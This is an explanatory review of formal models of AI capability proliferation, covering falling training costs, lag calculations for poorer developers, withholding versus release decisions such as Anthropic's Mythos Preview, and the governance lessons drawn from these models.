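# Abstract models of AI proliferation and their lessons for governance

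## What a model of AI proliferation is

Models of AI proliferation are simplified descriptions of how an AI capability spreads from the few developers who reach it first to many other actors, and how that spread affects society. In this literature, a capability is something an AI system can do in the world, such as finding security flaws in software. Researchers distinguish it from performance, which is the system's score on a direct technical measure. Most people who build these models work in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. They want to know whom governments and developers should allow to train and use powerful systems, how long a developer should withhold a system, and what everyone else should do in the meantime.

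In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that its new system, Claude Mythos Preview, surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The system had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. It later added about 150 more organisations, as it reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play". Whether or not he is right, the case raises the question of whether a developer in that position should withhold its model.

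Withholding the tool keeps it from attackers, but also from most of the people who maintain software. Whether withholding it is worthwhile depends on who else will get the capability, when, and with what effect. Anthropic itself expected such capabilities to spread soon. By July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. By the end of October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) was defending his judgement that its successor, GLM-5.3, had reached the level of Mythos, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

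The effect is harder to judge. Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked. After a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by that view but admitted he was nervous about it. A developer who withholds or releases an AI model is already acting on guesses about all of this. A formal model makes those guesses explicit, so others can change one and see whether the decision changes.

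### From capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new capability to its damage into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a new model to write deceptive emails aimed at particular employees of an arms manufacturer. Diffusion gave the criminal access to the model, and use is sending the emails. The initial harm occurs if someone falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact follows when a foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon.

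A policy can intervene just before any of these steps. The developer can leave the capability out or restrict who gets it. The manufacturer can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train the staff to spot fraud, or plant false documents among the real ones so that a stolen archive is worth less. Bernardi and colleagues use the term "adaptation" for measures like the manufacturer's, which lower the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

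*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the chain, points out that a person who wants to do harm nearly always needs more than a model. A system that designs toxins is of little use without the chemicals, so controls on chemicals also act on the chain. The same is true in cybersecurity. Lambert describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have had to get people to visit the site.

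Benefits and harms follow the same path for the first three steps. A maintainer may patch a program using the same AI model that an attacker uses, and restricting diffusion stops both. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Because of it, a proliferation model that counts only harms will nearly always support restriction.

Nobody models the whole chain in detail. Each family of models enlarges one part of it and treats the rest as given.

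| Family of models | Part of the chain | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Falling training costs | Development to diffusion | When can poorer actors afford to train a model to a fixed standard? |
| Rich and poor developers | Diffusion | Does the gap in performance between them close? |
| Number of actors | Diffusion to use | How fast does the chance of at least one disastrous use grow? |
| Attack and defence | Use to initial harm | Does wider possession help attackers or defenders more? |
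| Withholding and release | Policy acting on diffusion | Whom does a restriction delay, and by how much? |
| Preparation time | Policy acting between diffusion and impact | What can society do with the time it gains? |
| Speed of adoption | Use to benefit or impact | How fast should society take up a technology that carries some risk of disaster? |

### Proliferation, adoption and the five routes

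Proliferation is the spread of a given capability to more actors, by any route. Adoption is how many people and firms regularly use it. Either can increase without the other. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download in July 2026. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, so a small hospital could download the model but be unable to use it. Conversely, a firm that has paid for a model for a year and now starts using it on every project increases adoption but not proliferation.

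Usage in the literature varies. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, mostly write of "diffusion". Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, uses "proliferation" for a situation in which capable models are small, easy to hide and easy to modify. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, defines proliferation in *AI governance challenges part 3* as a rapid spread through free access, leaks or theft that leads to misuse. This last definition is less useful for a modeller than a neutral one, because it assumes in advance that spread does harm.

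A capability reaches a new actor by one of five routes. The simplest is independent training, where the actor builds its own model. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

AI can also spread when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. No one can recall the copies after release, and anyone who has one can run or retrain the model. They can also remove its safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes of GLM-5.2.

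With paid access, the model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can watch customers' requests, refuse them or close the account. OpenAI's Daybreak programme sorts approved security workers into two tiers of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the aim is to equip trusted defenders before attackers deploy offensive AI at scale. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI limited its strongest hacking model to a small group of vetted customers in the upper tier and reported that outside groups were trying to distil its models.

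Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which avoids much of the cost of developing the original. According to CFG, Stanford researchers spent under $600 in 2023 turning Meta's LLaMA model into a new one, Alpaca, using text from OpenAI. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry have suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was distilled from two American models. Axios reports the claim as unproven and says Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment.

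The last route is theft or leaks. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week several people had posted the files on public websites.

Most policies address only some of these routes. Commey observes that American controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Kembery similarly criticizes rules that take effect once a training run exceeds a set amount of compute, because they are based on the assumption that dangerous models are large and would not cover a small model with the same abilities.

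### Five mathematical tools

Modellers cannot follow every actor, so they group actors into classes. Pilz and colleagues group them by budget: large compute investors who push the frontier, secondary actors with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with little to spend. In their illustration, "Capability X" requires a fixed level of performance. As training gets cheaper, the large investor reaches that level at time 1, the secondary actor at time 2 and the individual at time 3. Commey groups actors by purpose and means: sophisticated adversaries who can pursue other routes to a withheld capability, opportunistic ones who misuse whatever is easy to get, and a scattered population of defenders. The choice of classes limits what we can conclude from a model. Pilz and colleagues' classes specify budgets but not motives, and we cannot infer anything about misuse from budgets alone.

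To connect spending with performance, many authors use a power law with diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, take theirs from published studies of language models:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of computing operations used in training, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The constant 1.7 is the lowest loss the formula allows, however much compute is used. With 10^20 operations, the formula gives a loss of about 2.55. Ten times as much compute lowers it to 2.29, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 2.12. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and 1.7, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

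Nobody knows when a given attacker will get hold of a substitute (another model or route that gives an adequate version of the withheld capability), so Commey treats the wait as random, with a constant chance per unit of time. The illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years, and a 1 − e^(−0.95), or about 61%, chance of having a substitute within one year.

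The rates for independent routes add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the 0.95 consists of 0.50 for independent training, 0.30 for distillation and 0.15 for theft. Perfect security against theft would lower the rate to 0.80 and lengthen the average wait to 1.25 years, a gain of about ten weeks. The assumptions that make this calculation easy also limit the model. Under a constant rate, an attacker who has been trying for two years is no closer to success than one who has just started. With independent waits, no single event can equip everybody at once, as a foreign release of weights might.

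Discounting lets a modeller compare events at different dates by multiplying the value of whatever happens t years from now by e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. At Commey's illustrative ρ of 0.35, a loss of 100 counts as about 70 if it falls a year from now and 35 if it falls in three years. A permanent harm of 1 a year adds up to 1/0.35, or about 2.86, if it begins today, and 2.01 if it begins a year later. The one-year delay cuts the discounted total by about 30%, even though the harm still arrives and never ends. At a discount rate of 0.05 the same delay would cut it by only 5%, so an argument for buying time can depend heavily on the choice of discount rate.

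None of these tools allows for people who react to one another, so modellers use what economists call a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a move, followers see it and respond, and the leader chooses with their responses in mind. For example, a developer might choose between releasing a model now and warning a software company six months before release. An emergency repair costs the company 4. With six months' notice, the repair prevents losses of 10, so the company pays for it. Without notice, the attacks arrive before most of the work is finished and the repair prevents losses of only 3, so the company does not make it. A developer that cares about the losses will give notice because it can foresee both responses. Commey cites a study of release timing by Landolt and colleagues that uses this structure. Commey's own analysis is simpler. It treats each actor's effort to obtain a substitute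 as independent of everyone else's, and it holds the resulting rates fixed when comparing policies.

### What each kind of model can establish

A conceptual model describes how quantities are related without giving them numbers. Pilz and colleagues write performance as p = f(i), where i is the money an actor invests in compute, and assume that f rises every year. A fixed standard of performance therefore gets cheaper (the access effect), and a fixed budget buys more performance (the performance effect). They state that they make no claim about the slopes of their curves. Such a model can show that the richest actors reach a capability first, and it can expose mistakes, such as the belief that cheaper training helps only small actors. It cannot show how long anything takes, or guarantee that an individual with a small budget ever reaches Capability X, since performance can rise every year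 and still level off below the required level.

An analytic model yields theorems. For example, Commey proves that, with constant rates, restricting an AI model gives sophisticated adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders get if and only if the adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate. Data could not refute this theorem but could make it irrelevant by showing that real rates are far from constant. The theorem also leaves open whether release would be better, which depends on misuse by opportunists and many other factors.

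When a model's equations are too complicated to prove a theorem about, the modeller runs a simulation, computing outcomes for many combinations of inputs. Commey compared four release policies at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, then repeated the comparison with narrower and wider ranges for those inputs. Keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 7.7% of cases with the narrower ranges and 32.3% with the wider ones. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Such a simulation can still show which inputs matter and refute the claim that one policy is best in all circumstances.

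A calibrated forecast also needs measured inputs and a check of its output against what happened. No such forecast exists for withholding. Commey lists six necessary quantities that nobody has measured, starting with how long sophisticated actors need to obtain a substitute. Gundlach and colleagues come closer to a calibrated forecast for the gap between rich and poor developers. They put published growth rates for hardware, algorithms and spending into their power law to estimate roughly when the rich developer's advantage peaks. Their comparison with the historical record is limited, and they call the data on training budgets inconclusive.

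Their work shows that a model can correctly predict the direction of a trend without reliably predicting its timing. One developer's budget grows exponentially and the other's stays fixed, but better chips and algorithms help both, so both approach the same minimum loss of 1.7 and the gap between them must eventually shrink. This holds for any positive exponent in the power law, but when the gap starts to shrink depends on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.155, the gap peaks a little over three years after the budgets diverge. With 0.057, from an older study of language models, the same formula gives about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues put it at about ten). A government could therefore use the model to learn whether the leaders' advantage in loss would last forever, but not whether it would last until 2030.

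Even whether the gap narrows or widens depends on an assumption, in this case that the loss has a floor. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point for measures with a ceiling, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. On these measures the poorer developer eventually catches up, however fast scores are rising. If we replace the loss with a measure that grows with the logarithm of compute and has no limit, the same two budgets produce a gap that widens by the same amount every year.

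## How falling costs spread a capability

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls over time, whatever measure of performance we choose. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The price fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Language models show a similar trend. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

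Pilz and colleagues, who collected these figures, use their model to argue that a capability will spread even if the first company to reach it never shares anything. By the time it spreads, that company may have developed something more powerful.

### The access and performance effects

The model was originally about data. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines what would happen if AI systems could learn as much from fewer examples. It finds only partly correct the expectation that companies with huge datasets would lose their advantage.

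In the model, d training examples produce performance f(d). The assumptions are that more data always improves performance and that, past some point, each extra example helps less than the one before. A better learning method makes d examples as useful as some larger number, g(d), used to be, so performance rises to f(g(d)). Anyone with d examples now gets a better system, which is the performance effect. If g also has no sudden jumps, someone with slightly fewer than d examples can now reach the old level f(d), which is the access effect.

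Pilz and colleagues replaced data with money. In their version, hardware price performance, f_h, converts an investment of i dollars into a number of computing operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts those operations into performance p. Combining them gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, each dollar buys more computing operations, and better algorithms achieve more with each operation. Suppose that $100 million buys 10^26 operations, which is just enough for Capability X. A year later, each dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms cut the number needed for the same result by a factor of 2.8. The same $100 million now buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which achieve as much as 3.92 × 10^26 would have a year earlier. A developer who wants only Capability X can now get it for $100 million / 3.92, or about $25.5 million.

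The factor of 1.4 comes from Pilz and colleagues, who report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The factor of 2.8 corresponds to Epoch AI's estimate, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, which gives almost the same product.

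### How long a poorer actor waits

To calculate the lag, we can assume that costs fall by a constant factor r every year. Let L be the budget with which the leader just reaches Capability X, and F the budget of a poorer follower. After t years the capability costs L / r^t. The follower can afford it when that equals F, so

t = ln(L/F) / ln(r)

With L at $100 million and r at 3.92, a small company with $1 million waits ln(100) / ln(3.92) = 4.61 / 1.37, or about 3.4 years. An individual with $1,000 has a budget ratio of 100,000 and waits 11.51 / 1.37, or about 8.4 years.

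By the time the small company reaches Capability X, compute efficiency has improved a hundredfold, so the leader's unchanged $100 million goes a hundred times as far as it did when the leader reached X. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, illustrates this moment with a leader that already has an even more dangerous Capability Y. When the individual reaches X, the leader's money goes 100,000 times as far. How much better the leader's model is by then depends on how quickly returns to compute diminish.

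The lag depends only on the ratio of the budgets and how fast costs fall. It does not depend on how performance changes with compute, which is convenient because that relationship is much harder to know than the budgets.

However, the formula counts only the compute for the final training run. Developers also pay for staff, experiments and data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. An individual who can afford a $1,000 training run in eight years may still lack good training data.

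### How fast algorithms improve

The rate of 2.8 is probably too low for recent models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of capability, C. They then related capability to the number of operations used in training, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and k for how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models average 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

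The uncertainty is very large. Each generation of LLaMA contributed only four models, and the estimate of k differs between generations. LLaMA 2 alone gives a yearly factor of about 4, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives about 20. Across all three generations, Ho and colleagues report a range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates more directly how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each of a series of capability levels, the author found the models that had successively set the record for reaching that level with the least training compute, then fitted a line through the records. The median rate of decline was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each level was close to 60. Individual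 levels gave anything from 2 to almost 30,000, which should make us wary of the average. The author's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

An easier comparison to interpret in the post is between Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open Chinese model, and a predecessor released seven and a half months earlier. Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better with only about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 in a year.

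Ho and colleagues and MIRI get different figures partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of the final training run. MIRI included them, reasoning that developers who are catching up can use whatever models already exist. Including them is more useful for studying proliferation, but it means that what looks like a training-cost estimate also reflects distillation. Record-setting models come from highly skilled teams, so an ordinary small company will probably improve more slowly.

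A critic commenting on the post raised two further problems. Developers may tune newer models more closely to the tests, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. The critic still agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catching up, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

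The following table combines each estimate with a hardware factor of 1.4 and shows how long the two followers wait for a capability that first cost $100 million.

| Yearly algorithmic factor | Yearly fall in cost | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.8 (halving every eight months) | 3.92 | 3.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 8.4 | 2.2 years | 5.4 years |
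| 10 (Epoch AI) | 14 | 1.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 16 (MIRI, median) | 22.4 | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 60 (MIRI, weighted average) | 84 | 1.0 year | 2.6 years |

The lag depends on the logarithm of the rate of algorithmic progress, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the estimate. Replacing 2.8 with 60 makes the rate 21 times as large but cuts the wait only to about a third. Errors at the low end matter more. The bottom of Ho and colleagues' range is no algorithmic progress, in which case the small company would depend entirely on cheaper chips and wait 13.7 years. Even Epoch AI's narrower interval puts the wait between 1.1 and 4.5 years, so a government could not safely plan around a single date.

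### Growing budgets and secret algorithms

The calculation so far holds every budget constant, but the largest developers have increased theirs rapidly. This growth lengthens the wait for later capabilities, though not for those the leader already has, because the leader reaches the later ones at a higher cost, which must then fall further before followers can afford them. If the leader's spending grows by a factor g each year, each year of growth adds ln(g) / ln(r) years to the lag.

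Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large investors doubled their spending on training every two years. With r at 3.92, that adds about three months to the lag each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at about 5 times a year, which suggests a much larger effect. If chips improve only 1.4 times a year, spending would have to grow about 3.6 times a year, adding 11 months to the lag each year. A company that kept its training budget at $1 million would then wait about eight years for a capability that the leader first reached five years from now, compared with 3.4 years for one reached today.

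Followers can also raise their budgets. If the small company doubled its spending every year, its wait for today's capability would fall from 3.4 years to 2.2.

Another simplification is that all developers get better algorithms at the same time. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. When methods are secret, other developers must wait for leaks, hire people who know the methods, or discover them independently. If each algorithmic advance reaches the follower a year late, the follower's lag increases by ln(2.8) / ln(3.92) years, or about nine months. Companies such as Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and probably get them earlier and more cheaply than their customers.

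Some advances are of little use to small developers even after publication. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports experiments on a language model of 165 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Together, three techniques that work at any scale cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times, but only to developers with enough compute to exploit it.

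Epoch AI's newsletter describes a similar result from comparing the transformer with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If such gains continue to grow with scale, using one value of r for everybody underestimates how long the $1,000 individual must wait. But the experiments stopped far below the size of current frontier models, so we do not know how large this error is.

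### Performance ceilings and market power

Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute cannot build a much better digit reader. A ceiling like this weakens the performance effect and lets followers match the leader, though it does not change how long they wait for a capability. If the capability is dangerous, defenders could lose the advantage of having a better model. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large developer could still run many more copies of an equally good model.

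A system can become much more useful even when its test score has little room to rise. Tucker and colleagues consider a system that performs a task correctly with probability p. On average it completes p / (1 − p) tasks before its first error, which is 99 tasks at an accuracy of 99% and 999 at 99.9%. Suppose a follower improves from 90% to 99% while the leader improves from 99% to 99.9%. The follower's accuracy rises by nine percentage points and the leader's by only 0.9, but the leader completes an average of 900 more tasks before an error, compared with 90 more for the follower.

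Leading developers may also keep their customers after others have matched their models. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching inconvenient. Tucker and colleagues add that a 5% increase in user engagement is worth more to a company that already has more users. These winner-takes-all effects matter for competition policy, but they do little to limit proliferation, because a criminal who wants to find flaws in software can use any sufficiently good model, whatever its developer's market share.

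### Routes around the training bill

The most important assumption is that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Paid access, theft and released weights all let an actor avoid paying for training, so the real lag before it gains a capability depends on the fastest route available.

When developers release model weights, how soon a capability spreads depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish. Suppose this developer has $50 million and the leader has $100 million. With r at 3.92, the publisher reaches Capability X ln(2) / ln(3.92) years, or about six months, after the leader. An individual with $1,000 would have to wait 8.4 years to train such a model, but can download it as soon as the publisher releases it. Running it may still be too expensive, as with Kimi K3.

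Released weights also make further training cheaper. Tucker and colleagues offer a simple way to think about this by distinguishing two kinds of improvement in data efficiency. The first multiplies everyone's data by the same factor, while the second adds the same amount to everyone's data. They consider the second suitable for modelling transfer learning, in which a developer reuses what a system has learned from one source to improve its performance on another problem.

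Relative inequality between developers stays the same when an advance multiplies everyone's data by the same factor, but shrinks when it adds the same amount to each. Suppose one developer has 1,000 examples and another has a million. Multiplying both by ten leaves the second with a thousand times as much. If a freely available model is instead worth an extra million examples to each, they have the equivalent of 1,001,000 and 2,000,000, and the ratio falls to about two. The lag formula assumes multiplication, so it does not apply when everyone starts from the same free model.

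Distillation is another way to reduce the compute a capability requires. DistilBERT, an early example described in Epoch AI's newsletter, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. At an r of 3.92, ordinary progress takes about 2.6 years to achieve the same reduction. However, distillation requires access to the original model, and a result from one small language model may not hold for every capability.

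### Why open models are only months behind

By 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 is at the short end of that range. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, it caught up with Claude Mythos Preview less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Rearranging the lag formula gives the budgets that would produce such short lags through falling training costs alone. The ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's is r^t, with t in years. At an r of 3.92, a four-month lag gives a ratio of 1.58, so the follower must spend about 63% as much as the leader. A seven-month lag gives a ratio of 2.2, so the follower must spend 45% as much. With the 6-fold algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, the follower needs 49% of the leader's budget for a four-month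 lag and 29% for a seven-month lag.

Even at the fastest rate in the table, a very poor developer could not stay close behind the leader. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, a developer four months behind the leader still needs about 23% of the leader's budget. For a developer with 1% of that budget to be only four months behind, costs would have to fall by a factor of a million a year.

There must be another explanation. Some publishers of open models may spend nearly as much on training as the leaders, and the size of Kimi K3 suggests that at least one of them spends heavily. Publishers may also save money through distillation, as Graphistry's researchers suspect happened with GLM-5.2, or learn methods from published research and former employees of leading companies. We cannot determine from the lag alone how much each of these contributes. A good score on narrow tasks may also exaggerate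 how close an open model is to the leading ones in real use.

A company with $1 million must still wait an estimated 3.4 years to train its own model, but it will rarely have to train one. The wait for training depends on broad trends in chips and algorithms, which no single company controls, while the four-month wait depends on a few developers continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, actors who could not pay for access or steal the weights would again have to wait for costs to fall.

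### The lessons for governments and developers

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should supervise the largest developers especially closely because they will usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability. Governments could require them to test models for such capabilities and assess the risks before release. Cloud companies, which rent out much of the world's AI compute, could check who their customers are and stop harmful uses.

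This argument works only for capabilities that need a lot of compute. Pilz and colleagues themselves mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Training it took about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. They warn that similar specialised tools could help someone develop a biological weapon, and a government that watched only the biggest spenders could easily miss such tools.

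Falling costs also make any fixed compute threshold less useful over time. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after about 2.2 years. At a factor of 6 a year, it will take about 1.3 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore argues that inspectors must monitor more and more compute, or a large amount from the beginning.

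Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. They want large developers to warn governments when this period starts and to protect their model weights from theft. Annual reports might be adequate if other actors needed 3.4 years to gain the capability, but if they needed only four months, many reports would arrive after it had spread.

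Governments would then need to prepare for many people to have the capability. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from making a pathogen even if they had a capable model. They also want leading developers to use their better models to build defensive tools before weaker models become common. Where defence looks too difficult, they advise governments to develop ways of restricting the capability before it appears.

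A leader that discovers a dangerous capability could also refuse to deploy it, or agree with its rivals to pause development. Pilz and colleagues expect such a pause to work only while few actors can train the model. At an r of 3.92, the budget needed to train it falls by about three-quarters in each year of the pause. The fall may be slower if the leaders also stop improving their algorithms, but cheaper chips alone would still halve the cost about every two years.

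## Whether smaller developers catch up with the leaders

By the time a small company reaches Capability X, 3.4 years after the leader, the leader has improved further, so we cannot tell from the lag alone whether the gap in capability is shrinking. A government needs to know this to judge whether a few companies will control the best AI permanently or only for a while.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argued in 2025 that "meek" developers with small, fixed budgets will eventually have models almost as good as anyone's. In July 2026, Alex Fogelson, Zachary Brown and the same three researchers revised that claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They argue that the gap between these developers and the leaders closes on some measures of performance but never on others, even when both measures describe the same skill.

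### The argument that the gap closes

The first of the 2025 argument's three premises is the power law introduced earlier, in which more compute lowers a model's loss towards a floor of 1.7. At 10^20 operations, the loss is 0.85 above that floor.

The second premise is that better chips and algorithms help everybody equally. At the yearly rates used in the last section, 1.4 times for chips and 2.8 times for algorithms, a fixed budget buys 3.92 times as much effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data) each year.

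The third premise is that only the leader's spending grows, by a factor of 3.57 a year. The leader's effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year. Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper.

Write a for the yearly growth of the follower's effective compute, b for the leader's, g for the growth of the leader's spending and α for the exponent in the power law. The gap in loss after t years is

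ΔL(t) = 0.85 × (a^(−αt) − b^(−αt))

Both terms shrink towards zero. The leader's shrinks faster, which opens the gap, but the leader soon has little loss left to remove while the follower still has plenty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time at which the gap peaks:

t* = ln(ln b / ln a) / (α × ln g)

Here ln b / ln a is 2.64 / 1.37, or 1.93, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.658. Dividing that logarithm by 0.155 × 1.273 gives 3.3 years. By then the follower's loss is 2.12 and the leader's is 1.92, a gap of 0.20. The gap falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty.

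The table below repeats the calculation for the older exponent of 0.057 and for 0.093. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the second value in their own experiments on small language models, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

| Exponent α | Gap peaks after | Leader's budget at the peak, relative to the follower's | Follower's distance from the floor halves every |
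|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.155 | 3.3 years | 70 times | 3.3 years |
| 0.093 | 5.6 years | 1,200 times | 5.5 years |
| 0.057 | 9.1 years | 100,000 times | 8.9 years |

The third column is the easiest to apply to real developers, because they did not all start with $1,000. A leader with $100 million has 100,000 times the budget of an individual with $1,000. If α is 0.155, the gap between them peaked long ago, which fits the brief's remark that the largest developers may already have had their biggest advantage. If α is 0.057, the gap is peaking about now.

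Because a difference of 0.20 in loss means little to most people, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson translate it into the amount of text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better. A judge who accepts a 5% chance of error needs about 2.65 / ΔL tokens (words or pieces of words), where ΔL is the difference in loss, and a human reader would need many more. The ideal judge needs 13 tokens at the peak difference of 0.20, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty.

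They also admit that a small difference in average loss could hide a large difference in ability. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so learning to add improves a model's average loss only slightly, but it makes the model far more useful to an accountant.

### Running costs and the evidence so far

Developers also have to pay for inference, or running the model after training. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson apply the same reasoning to this cost. They assume that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, so a user with $1 to spend on a task waits about 3.1 years (ln(1,000) / ln(9)) for performance that costs $1,000 today. *The Price of Progress* (2025) supports a similar rate. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell between fivefold and tenfold a year, which implies a wait of 3.0 to 4.3 years.

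A richer user can buy more inference, but the returns diminish. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems in one attempt, and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer from several attempts. On the kind of curve researchers often fit to such results, 100 attempts might solve 85% of the problems and 10,000 attempts 98%. The first hundredfold increase adds 65 percentage points and the second only 13.

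Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson looked for convergence in data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models. They found that capabilities converged quickly among models with the same inference price, though they call this evidence sparse. They found no clear pattern when they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough guide to training cost.

Later evidence also suggests that people with little hardware are not far behind the leaders. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming processor costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests than large ones, so the lag in real use may be longer.

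The gap between open and closed models has not visibly shrunk. In October 2025, Epoch AI put it at three months, or 7 points, on a combined index of capability. For early 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months, which corresponds to 8 points. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

These lags are a poor test of the argument because the companies that publish open models do not have fixed budgets. On a combined scale like Ho and colleagues', which rises with the logarithm of compute, a steady gap means the follower keeps a roughly constant fraction of the leader's effective compute, whereas a company that never raised its budget would fall further behind every year.

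In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to always be catching up with closed ones, but he thinks that reducing the gap to a single number, as these figures do, hides which capabilities each model has.

### Meek and mighty metrics

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* replaces the loss with any smooth measure of performance, P(C), that rises or stays level as effective compute C grows. Performance never falls because a developer can discard a new model that is worse than the old one.

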